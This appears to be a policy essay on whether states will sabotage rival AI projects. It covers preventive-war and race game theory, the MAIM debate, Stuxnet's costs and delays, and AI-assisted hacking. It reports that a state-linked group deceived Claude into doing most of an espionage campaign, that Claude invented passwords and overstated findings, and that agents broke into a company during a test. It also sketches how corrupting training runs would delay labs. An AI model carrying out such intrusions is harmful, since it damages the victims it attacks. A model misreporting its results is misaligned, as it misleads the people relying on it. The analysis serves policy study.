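Political scientists have studied a larger version of this decision, preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly and there should usually be some settlement that both sides would prefer. One reason they may fail to reach it is a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to be generous once it is strong, but it will then have little reason to keep its promise. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that large and rapid shifts in power create this problem.

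A small example shows why the size of the shift matters. Two states are competing for benefits worth 100, with 10 available today and 90 in the future. A war would leave each side 10 worse off, and each currently has an even chance of winning everything. The declining state therefore expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting now.

If the declining state waits, its chance of winning a later war will fall to 20%. Its rival can give it at most the 10 units available today, and after that need only offer what the declining state could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 90 − 10 = 8. Waiting therefore brings at most 10 + 8 = 18 units, so the declining state attacks. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 45%, waiting could bring as much as 40.5 units, and a peaceful settlement would be possible.

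A decisive capability would be an extreme case of such a shift. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would take comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers a partial remedy in which the United States could write into its AI's specifications that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a successor without that safeguard. He thinks the United States may be reluctant to accept such a tight constraint. China would also have to verify that the safeguard was real.

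Fearon and Powell mostly take the shift in power as given. In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) treat it as the result of a decision to invest in weapons. If a rival could see the investment clearly and would find it worthwhile to attack in response, investing would be pointless, so there would be no weapons programme and no war. But if the rival cannot see clearly, a state may gamble on a secret programme, and the rival may attack a programme that does not exist. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

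Mistakes should be much more common with sabotage than with war, because a government loses less by attempting sabotage. A war in which it lost 300 units but removed the danger entirely would be worth fighting only if p were above 30%, while the cyber operation in the first example is worthwhile above 1.7%. A government could think it sensible to sabotage every programme it gave a 2% chance of being a bid for dominance, even though, if its estimates were accurate, it would attack 49 harmless programmes for every dangerous one.

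All of this depends on how much power AI would confer. Fearon himself, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND, thinks AI is unlikely to make possible either a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one. Such plans are extremely complex and nobody can test them realistically, while the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

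If Fearon is right, L is much smaller than the most frightened officials believe. Reducing L from 1,000 to 100 would raise the first threshold from 1.7% to 17%, and the second from 6.5% to 65%. But Karl Mueller observes in another chapter of the same collection that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still lead to preventive action.

### Two models of the race from RAND

The decision rule applies to one government at a time. Game theory can show what happens when both governments reason the same way. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace people at most tasks of economic or military importance. In the paper's first model, the two countries choose only once. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but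 the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, where neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

The decision rule can produce a prisoner's dilemma. In the payoffs below, which are invented and not Root's, sabotage reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.5 but brings a competitive gain of 2, while the victim loses 5. Neither side can retaliate because neither gets another turn.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 sabotages |
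|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 0 for each | −5 for State 1, +1.5 for State 2 |
| **State 1 sabotages** | +1.5 for State 1, −5 for State 2 | −3.5 for each |

State 1 is better off by 1.5 if it sabotages, whatever State 2 does, and the same is true of State 2. Both therefore sabotage and end up with −3.5, although both would have had zero if neither had sabotaged.

Real states face each other more than once. Suppose each state promises to hold back until it catches the other cheating, and to sabotage in every round from then on. A state that cheats gains 1.5 now but, once caught, loses 3.5 in every later round. If cheating is always caught, holding back is the better choice when the chance that the contest continues after each round is above 30%. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, but still possible. If the victim recognises sabotage only 30% of the time and otherwise blames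 a bug, the chance of continuing has to be above 59%.

In his own extensions, Root adds repeated play, the arrival of destabilising "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Game theorists often look to repeated play as a route to cooperation, but permanent mutual sabotage can also be an equilibrium of a repeated game. In Root's final extension, which includes the growing risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that does not share its developers' aims, the two countries may have reason to cooperate on preventing the technology's spread.

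*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND paper, models speed instead of sabotage. It assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI first. Each chooses whether to develop it at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less on reducing risks. The winner receives a payoff of A and the loser receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by an amount that reflects the added risk of catastrophe, called k here to distinguish it from the cost of a cyber operation.

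When both go at the normal pace, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − k. Subtracting the first from the second gives the benefit of breaking ranks:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − k

If this is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both will accelerate. If it is negative, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. A country whose rival has accelerated faces the shared risk anyway, so it may as well accelerate too.

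For example, suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and the slower country has a 30% chance of winning. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 50% to 70%, a gain of 0.2 × 80 = 16 before subtracting the shared risk. If that risk lowers each country's expected value by 10, both accelerate and expect 50 each, although each would expect 60 if both held back. If the reduction is 30, neither gains by accelerating, provided each trusts the other to hold back.

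Abraham and colleagues also consider a race lasting many rounds, with a fixed chance of AGI in each. In the simplest version, the countries choose their speeds at the start and keep to them. Mutual restraint is stable if

((1 − s) / s) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − k] < C − F

Here s is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns in the meantime when both hold back, and F is what it earns when it alone accelerates. In the example with a shared risk of 10, the bracketed term equals 6. Holding back then has to earn at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and at least 6 more if the chance is 50%. It is therefore harder for both countries to hold back when they expect AGI sooner.

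That condition is hard to meet, because accelerating may well bring greater benefits before AGI arrives too. Cooperation is easier if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other cheats. Then, if AGI is unlikely enough in any given round, it is enough that mutual restraint brings greater benefits before AGI arrives than mutual acceleration does. But the threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

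The model leaves out uncertainty about what a rival wants, which is the first step towards low-level conflict. Both countries know all the payoffs and agree about the risks. Abraham and colleagues list incomplete information and differing perceptions among possible extensions. In the model, the countries also cannot sabotage each other.

If the slower country could disrupt the faster one enough to raise its own chance of winning from 30% to 40%, the advantage from accelerating alone would fall from 16 to 8. This is less than the shared risk of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. The calculation is incomplete, since the faster country might use sabotage too, but it illustrates the main idea behind MAIM, which is that the prospect of sabotage makes racing less attractive.

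### MAIM according to its proponents

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state whose rival is about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of its AI, and everyone would be in danger if it didn't. They conclude that powerful states would disable such a project before it could succeed.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a range of possible responses. A state could begin with espionage to learn what to target, then move to covert sabotage, in which hackers or compromised insiders spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling systems or a nearby power plant. Physical attacks on data centres come next, though they think these are probably unnecessary. In the most serious cases, states might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

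Proponents of MAIM predict that no state will bid for dominance if it knows its rivals can sabotage the attempt. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay by MAIM proponents Hendrycks and Khoja, predicts that MAIM will become "the default regime" as governments recognise the danger. The regime depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting them too heavily. They also recommend that states agree on which kinds of AI development would provoke sabotage, make the sequence of responses clear in advance, and let rivals verify what is happening.

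Delaney separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that states should try to bring it about. He divides the prediction into three premises, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China sabotages:

1. China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
2. If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
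3. If both of these hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Treating these as largely independent gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously and still think it will probably not happen.

Low-level conflict is considerably more likely than the full regime that Delaney's estimate covers. A string of cyberattacks that each delayed an American lab by a week would count as continual disruption, but the delays might never add up to six months. Continual disruption also doesn't require the United States to back down. Delaney also notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, unlike missile strikes on each other's civilian AI projects.

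### Would the threat be credible?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raised several objections soon after the proposal appeared, and Mazarr later restated them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One objection is that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

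This is a strong objection to the idea that a state could destroy its rival's entire AI industry. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a hacker could spoil one training run, but it also suggests that spoiling one run might have little effect. If a single operation removed 1% of the danger instead of 10%, the threshold in the first example would be 17%, and frightened governments would have much less reason to attempt one.

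Hendrycks and Khoja base their answer on conspicuous data centres, lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips, which they say are fragile enough for powerful states to block for months or years. Their case is strongest while frontier AI development stays concentrated in a few places, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that development could spread across many sites or move underground.

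Wildeford and Delaney also argue that the risk of retaliation might deter a state from threatening sabotage. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they say allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Under the decision rule, the fear of retaliation could outweigh even a very large feared loss.

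A commenter defending MAIM under the article says a state could plausibly protect its AI projects by threatening all-out retaliation, but that this would be destabilising. Such a threat is much more believable as a response to missiles than to an unexplained fault in a training run, so it may push rivals towards smaller, quieter sabotage without ending it.

Attribution is also disputed. Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear deterrence works partly because a victim knows who attacked it, whereas cyberattacks are often hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this confuses two kinds of deterrence. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it needs to know who attacked. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to disable a dangerous project before it succeeds, and the state running the project can fear this without knowing which rival would do it.

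That answer seems right as far as it goes, but it fits poorly with their proposal that states use early, limited sabotage to tell a rival that it has gone too far. It is difficult for one operation to be both deniable and a clear warning. A rival that thinks the failure was a bug won't know it has been warned, and one that suspects sabotage but blames the wrong country will draw the wrong lesson.

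### Would the threat stop a rival from racing?

Rehman and colleagues argue that even a credible threat might fail to deter, because a state that stops its AI programme loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy its programme. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a racing state, its rivals will stop nine bids in ten, and each bid takes effort worth 5 whether or not it succeeds. A bid still has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, so bidding is better than giving up. To deter the state, its rivals would have to stop more than 95% of bids or impose some further penalty.

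*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argues that deterrence generally requires the threatened loss to be greater than what the other side could gain. Rivals must also be able to see when someone crosses the line, and the forbidden act must be impossible without crossing it. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its present form does not meet the requirements for stable deterrence.

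Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Threatening particular methods, especially a fully automated cycle of AI research, may encourage the state to choose less dangerous ones. The state will also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it keeps going after several rounds of limited sabotage, its rivals will know much more about its intentions.

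The last point is doubtful. An innocent state might also refuse to stop after foreign hackers had damaged its data centres, and it would want better protection. The attacker would then treat this response as evidence of hostility, which is the mistake that the security dilemma describes. Refusal would be better evidence if the state had an easy and reliable way to prove that its programme was harmless.

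Hendrycks and Khoja think the lack of an obvious moment to act is less of a problem, because red lines need not be precise to deter. American generals have left unclear how much damage to American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested the limit. Similarly, Delaney argues that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that it would probably be more aggressive if nothing were forbidden.

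Both examples concern acts that the victim would notice fairly quickly, but crossing an ambiguous line in AI research may leave no visible sign, a problem raised in AI Frontiers. Rehman and colleagues worry that rivals would watch each other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that the danger comes from the race itself, but a doctrine of acting on suspicion could still make it worse.

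Mazarr has a more basic disagreement. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, with some fields advancing long before others. Even a great advance on a computer would take years to become new factories or weapons. On this view, power would not shift suddenly in the way Powell thought dangerous, and states would have much less reason to sabotage their rivals. Mazarr adds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most accounts suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. If he is right, these beliefs are evidence that neither government currently has the fear that MAIM requires, though he acknowledges that this could change.

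The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article replies that a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability once AI systems do the research. A country six months behind might be close to its rival if progress is slow, but hopelessly outmatched if it is fast. This is probably the most important disagreement in the debate, because the answer determines both the size of the feared loss and whether there is time to see it coming.

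### Calm or continual sabotage?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) discourages only bids for dominance. If it worked perfectly, no state would make such a bid, and the threatened sabotage would go unused, as nuclear weapons do under nuclear deterrence. But MAIM would still give states no reason to stop minor disruption undertaken for competitive advantage.

MAIM's defenders also describe many actions that fall short of a decisive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja write that preparing disruptions against a rival's technology is part of a cyber command's job even when little is at stake, and they want limited sabotage to serve as a warning. The comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article classifies the theft of a model's weights as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Such theft is espionage, and counting it as sabotage would make almost any spying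 between the United States and China look like confirmation of MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare disrupting a rival's AI work to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet became public in 2010, and they still described those efforts as ongoing in September 2025. That looks much more like a long campaign of sabotage than like calm. The comparison is an imperfect guide to the United States and China, because Iran had no comparable way to threaten the American nuclear programme. Two equally vulnerable states might restrain each other, or they might each run such a campaign.

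The decision rule suggests how to identify the motive behind sabotage. If the motive is fear of dominance, attacks should become more frequent after alarming news, such as signs that a rival has automated its AI research, and should concentrate on the projects closest to the frontier. If the motive is ordinary competition, attacks should continue even when there is no such news and should target the companies that are most profitable to delay, including some whose models could not plausibly be seen as a bid for dominance.

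## What cyberattacks cost, and how AI is changing the cost

A state will be tempted to disrupt a rival only if it can afford the attack and expects it to work. Scholars still dispute whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* found. One reason is that costs differ enormously between kinds of operation.

Probing costs the least because software can scan thousands of networks for known weaknesses, and a failed attempt wastes very little. An attacker who would accept any of a hundred companies as a target can also choose the one that is easiest to breach.

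Lasting access takes more effort because the intruder has to stay hidden. Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, explained in Lawfare that victims can shut intruders out fairly easily once they discover them, so months of work can be lost within hours.

Cyberattacks cost the most when they must disrupt a target precisely and reliably, because this requires reconnaissance, tailored code and testing. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, cited in Huntley and Shives's (2025) survey of the debate, argue that people overlook this expense because they see how easily hackers deceive their victims and wrongly conclude that attacks are easy.

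Slayton (2017) argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that it is misguided to ask whether cyberspace as a whole favours attackers, because the answer depends on who the two sides are and what each is trying to do. She compares the value of an operation to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of defending, minus the cost of defence. In her view, attackers have mostly succeeded because their goals were simpler and because defenders managed their systems badly.

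### What Stuxnet cost

Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, gives some idea of what attackers spend money on. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to the attack, so most accounts rely on what anonymous officials told reporters. According to The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), the operation dates from 2006. It began with software that mapped how the plant's computers controlled its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The NSA and an Israeli unit then wrote the sabotage software, and officials tested it on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. They divided the tests among several national laboratories so that even trusted staff would not guess the purpose.

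The first attacks came in 2008. While the centrifuges spun out of control, the control room received signals that everything was normal, and the planners hoped Iran would blame bad parts or incompetent engineers. Kamiński (2020) adds in *Operation "Olympic Games"* that the operation depended on people with physical access to the plant, some of whom may not have known they were helping.

Slayton estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. She explains in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that the main expense was intelligence. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running a plant by word of mouth, so hackers cannot find it on a computer. Someone has to obtain it in person, which is slow and dangerous.

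Secrecy was expensive too. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) reproduces an estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, partly because the attackers needed a working mock-up that ran on real uranium gas. A state attacking machinery could save much of this money if it did not mind being noticed, but it would lose the deniability that is supposed to make disruption tempting.

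All these figures are rough. In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton describes her own as order-of-magnitude estimates made with hindsight, and points out that successful intruders rarely reveal the false starts they paid for. At least one other cost model found the opposite, with defenders spending seven dollars for every dollar attackers spent. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, since it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant with fairly cheap protection. Slayton replies that it deserves study because it achieved something many states want to do. Both points seem right. Stuxnet is good evidence that precise sabotage can be very expensive, but a single case can't show what such sabotage usually costs.

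Slayton also found that Stuxnet's cost hardly mattered. The governments involved seem to have valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. If Stuxnet cost $300 million, a figure within her range, and each day of delay is worth an equal share of the $10 billion, the attackers broke even after about 11 days of delay. Her work therefore undermines the idea that sabotage is cheap, but a determined state may still pay for it.

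### How long Stuxnet delayed Iran

Most estimates of the delay are much longer than 11 days, but they vary widely. Slayton puts it at less than three months. Kamiński, drawing on a study by Albright and colleagues, gives about a year. The blog emptywheel quotes a newspaper report that the Obama administration's internal estimates were 18 months to two years, though some experts were sceptical because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, finds the evidence circumstantial and inconclusive, and thinks the 2009 version of the worm may have benefited Iran overall.

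These writers are partly measuring different things. The administration's figures concerned the whole sabotage programme and Iran's progress towards a weapon, while Barzashka studied enrichment data. Even the physical damage is uncertain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), the Institute for Science and International Security found that Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than it would expect from ordinary breakage. The New York Times' sources said nearly 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges went out of action a few weeks after the worm became public in summer 2010. The two accounts may describe different events, or one of them may have the date wrong.

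The larger problem is that nobody knows what Iran would have achieved without Stuxnet. The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes Barzashka's view that there was clearly no setback in the period she studied, although growth might have been faster without the attack.

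Stuxnet also had effects beyond the damage to centrifuges. According to Barzashka, it made Iran more careful about protecting its plants. Slayton thinks it probably made Iran more determined to enrich uranium and encouraged it to develop its own cyber operations. But Kamiński argues that the operation gave Washington an alternative to bombing Iran and helped discourage Israel from bombing it. Stuxnet may therefore have succeeded politically even if it delayed Iran's nuclear program very little.

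International inspectors reported on Iran's enrichment throughout this period, yet the estimates still differ by a factor of eight or more. A state that tampered with a rival's training run would have no such reports, so it might never learn whether it had gained a month or nothing, and therefore whether the operation was worth repeating.

### Speed, intensity and control

Stuxnet took years to prepare, did limited damage, and still got out of its creators' control. Kamiński reports that it spread to more than 100,000 computers around the world, though it did little harm to them because it was built for specific equipment in Iran. Maschmeyer (2021) argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that such problems are connected, because attackers want speed, intensity and control, but when they gain more of one they tend to lose some of the other two.

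Cyberattacks are difficult because the attacker is working with somebody else's machines. Learning how an unfamiliar system behaves takes time, so an attacker in a hurry knows less about what the operation will do. A more intense effect usually requires interfering with more systems, or more important ones, which gives the victim more chances to notice and creates more ways for things to go wrong. Study and testing improve control but take time, during which the victim may discover the intrusion.

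Maschmeyer bases his argument on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Just Security cites similar evidence from Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that Russian cyber operations became much less sophisticated within weeks of the invasion. The operators had used up what they had prepared and turned to cruder methods against whatever targets were available.

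The trade-off is a tendency rather than a law. Healey (2022) disputes what Maschmeyer concludes from it, arguing that he underrates cyber operations by ignoring several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can use them in many settings, but that they become less effective, and so less attractive, as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Some of the slowness may come from bureaucracy. War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could help within hours because it inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency, not because the technology requires it. A reorganisation could reduce that part of the delay.

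If Maschmeyer is broadly right, cyber sabotage is least suited to the emergency that most worries MAIM's proponents. A government that believes its rival is months from a decisive capability needs an operation that is quick, powerful and reliable all at once. Low-level disruption is less demanding, because a state that wants to slow a competitor by a few days can wait for an opportunity, accept a small effect and tolerate failure. The trade-off is therefore a strong argument against expecting decisive cyberattacks, but a fairly weak one against expecting continual minor ones.

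### What would delay an AI project

A frontier AI project is probably cheaper to disrupt than a centrifuge plant. Its main product is information, so an attacker can affect it without breaking any machinery. Much of what an attacker would want to know is also stored on computers, in code, training records and staff messages. This would reduce the need for the human spying that made Stuxnet so expensive, although experienced researchers surely know things they have never written down.

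But a cheap effect may also be easy to undo. The lengths of time below are rough judgements.

| Effect | What the company has to do | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Computers stop or slow down | Restore power, cooling or service | Hours to days |
| Files disappear or are obviously corrupt | Return to the last good copy | Days |
| Training goes wrong without anyone noticing | Find out when the problem began and repeat the work since then | Weeks to months |
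| Specialised equipment burns out | Replace it | Months, or longer if it is scarce |
| Every copy of the model is gone | Start again | As long as the training had taken |

Companies save copies of a model during training so that they don't have to start again after a fault. Suppose the company in the earlier example saves a copy every day and keeps them all. If intruders erase the working version on day 21, the company loses at most a day of training, plus perhaps three days spent checking its systems. If they instead start corrupting the training on day 21 and nobody notices until day 51, the company has to return to the copy from day 20 and repeat about a month's work. If it had kept only the last two weeks of copies, all of them would be corrupt and it would have to start from the beginning.

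In this example the delay depends mostly on how long the damage goes unnoticed. Hiding the attack was one of the largest costs of Stuxnet, so the operations that would cause the longest delays are probably more expensive. Their results are also uncertain, because an attacker tampering with a training run from outside may have no effect, or may cause a failure so obvious that engineers go back to an earlier copy that evening.

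Suspicion can add to the delay. A company that finds an intruder may stop work to check all its systems, including those the intruder never touched. According to Kamiński, one participant in the operation against Iran told David Sanger of The New York Times that the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid". An AI company might similarly lose more time to doubting its own engineers than to the original fault.

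### What AI agents can already do

AI has reduced the labour needed for a break-in. The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. The company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002. The operators chose about 30 targets around the world, built a framework for the attack, and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, from looking for weaknesses to copying data. The campaign succeeded against only a few targets.

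*The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) gives several reasons for caution. A company that sells an AI model may exaggerate what the model can do, and security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical details they needed to check its account. The operation relied almost entirely on known, publicly available tools, which well-equipped defenders can detect. Claude also sometimes invented passwords, or claimed to have found secret information that was already public. Maschmeyer concludes that the automation made the group more efficient but not more effective, and that the group would probably have failed against any particular valuable target.

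The point about efficiency is convincing. If AI really did 80 to 90% of the work, and the tasks were of similar size, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The point about effectiveness is weaker, because nobody knows how often human hackers would have succeeded against the same 30 targets. A spy agency may also be satisfied with a method that usually fails. If each attempt on a laboratory had a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a laboratory that notices the first will be on guard, but a low success rate matters much less when trying again takes little work.

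Other cases from 2025 and early 2026 show AI doing simple work on a large scale. In June 2025 an AI system called Xbow reached the top of the rankings on HackerOne, a website where people report security flaws. It had submitted nearly 1,000 reports, though a researcher who reviewed them considered many fairly basic. A small group of activists used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. They had to give the models more than 1,000 instructions, and Maschmeyer points out that human hackers had stolen more than 15 times as much data from the same government a month earlier.

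These cases are a poor guide to what newer models can do. According to Just Security, Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems, found that leading models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 but 60% by late autumn. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability. A model at this level may be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or substantially help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the next level, "Critical", in September 2026, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI made both classifications itself and described the first as a precaution.

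A 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, written by the same people as the Just Security article, describes "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", systems that could run a whole cyber operation without human help. To qualify, a system would have to manage an operation that now takes roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and costs at least $1 million. According to the report, such a system could be technically feasible before 2030. Its owner could run many copies at once, which would remove the shortage of skilled people that limits even powerful states.

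That forecast depends on trends in tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling about every eight months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported results ahead of that trend. But a forecast based on these results assumes that the test tasks resemble real operations. Completing every step of an exercise does not show that an agent could stay hidden for months from people looking for it, unless the exercise included such people.

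The US government's cybersecurity agency issued an alert in late 2026 about agentic attack frameworks such as Artex, which suggests that officials are already concerned about automated attacks. But the alert does not measure how well these tools work against a well-defended network.

Slayton found that skilled labour dominated the costs of Stuxnet on both sides, so AI could make similar sabotage cheaper. The savings would be limited if AI replaced only the hackers, because the labour also included nuclear engineers and spies. Suppose hacking accounts for 40% of the cost of an operation, and human spying and physical tests account for the rest. Even if AI did all the hacking for free, the operation would still cost 60% as much as before.

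The saving could be larger for an attack on an AI laboratory because more of the useful information is on its network. Just Security describes AI software that could sort through files inside a victim's network and send back only the most valuable, which would make spying quicker and lower the risk of discovery. Google's Threat Intelligence Group has already seen early versions of such software in use. Just Security's example of an operation at its threshold is also espionage, China's 2015 theft of security clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management. Automating that theft would be a remarkable achievement, but it would not show that an agent could disrupt a training run in a predictable way.

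### The case that AI will help defenders more

Maschmeyer expects AI to favour defenders, especially when powerful states attack large organisations. Attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and he thinks current AI is good at detection but poor at deceiving in original ways. A large organisation also has more data about normal activity on its network, which helps its AI detect anything unusual. Automation might even make the most capable hackers less effective by making their work more predictable and introducing mistakes.

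Slayton gave another reason in earlier work. She describes attackers and defenders as searching for the same hidden flaws, one to exploit them and the other to fix them. A complex system has so many flaws that the defender will probably miss some. But the defender has complete access to its own system, while the attacker can reach only parts of it. A company can also run the attackers' tools on its own software before anyone else can.

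A company's chance of having fixed every flaw that attackers find depends on how many they find and what share of all its flaws it has fixed. If attackers find 10 flaws and the company has fixed a random 90% of all its flaws, the chance that it has fixed all 10 is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If AI helps the attackers find 50 flaws but also helps the company fix 99%, the chance that it has fixed all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 61%. But if the company's AI finds 99% of the flaws and its staff fix only 90% of the total, that chance falls to 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

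So defenders must do more than find flaws quickly, as Maschmeyer accepts. His prediction holds only if organisations fix flaws faster than many do now, both sides keep adopting AI, and AI keeps the weaknesses of today's language models. The last condition looks the most doubtful. He wrote in April 2026, before OpenAI classified Astra as "Critical" and before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that July.

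Just Security is less optimistic about repairs. Attackers have historically found and exploited flaws faster than defenders could fix them, and small utilities, hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software already struggle to follow basic good practice. AI can also add to defenders' work. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used free program for transferring data, stopped paying people to report flaws because they were receiving so many poor reports written with AI.

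A frontier AI company should be able to defend itself much better than a rural hospital can, because it has money, skilled engineers and early access to the best models. In the long run, this probably favours the company over all but the most capable attackers, provided it makes security a priority. Hendrycks and Khoja think most laboratories have not done so. Smaller suppliers are more vulnerable, and an attacker who can't get into the laboratory may try the contractor that maintains its cooling system.

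Maschmeyer warns that stronger defences could make unintended escalation more likely, because states might respond by risking more on a single dramatic strike.

### Which operations are now cheaper

AI has most clearly made probing cheaper, because probing is repetitive and failed attempts have few consequences. Espionage against badly defended networks has also become cheaper, as the Mexican case suggests, even if Anthropic exaggerated its own case. Breaking into well-defended networks may be getting cheaper too, if tests like Irregular's are a good guide.

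It is less clear whether AI has made it easier for intruders to stay in a network once inside. AI helps them hide, but it also helps defenders look for them, and public cases provide little evidence of how long automated intruders can last against a capable opponent. No public evidence shows that AI has made precise, reliable disruption easier. Better AI would probably help with planning and testing, but an attacker would still have to learn how a particular project works and guess how its staff will respond.

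Cheaper operations may also have little effect on a government's decision to attack. In the first example of the decision rule, cutting the cost of an operation from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the threshold for attacking only from 1.7% to 1.3%, because most of the expected loss comes from retaliation. If clumsy automated work also raised the chance of identification from 30% to 40%, the threshold would return to 1.7%. AI should matter more to a state that already wants to carry out more operations than it has hackers for.

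## Identifying the attacker, including AI agents acting without orders

Under the decision rule, the case for disruption depends heavily on how likely the victim is to identify the attacker. The 1.7% threshold in the first example is based on a 30% chance of identification. The threshold would be 0.5% if the victim never identified the attacker and 4.5% if it always did, or 20.5% in the version with harsher retaliation.

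Attribution involves three questions, and a good answer to one may leave the next open:

1. Which machines did the attacker use?
2. Which group operated them?
3. Which government, if any, gave the order?

Feng reports that the domains the United States seized in August 2026 belonged to two hacking platforms, and that US authorities said a state-sponsored group called QTFY had created and run them. Outsiders can rarely check who was giving a group its orders, though they can fairly easily check that a domain has changed hands.

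Private contractors make it harder to work out who gave the order. A hacking company may serve several government agencies, or break into a network on its own initiative and look for a buyer afterwards. Investigators could identify the company, and even the employee at the keyboard, without learning whether any official had asked for the operation. (Chinese contractors are a well-documented example.)

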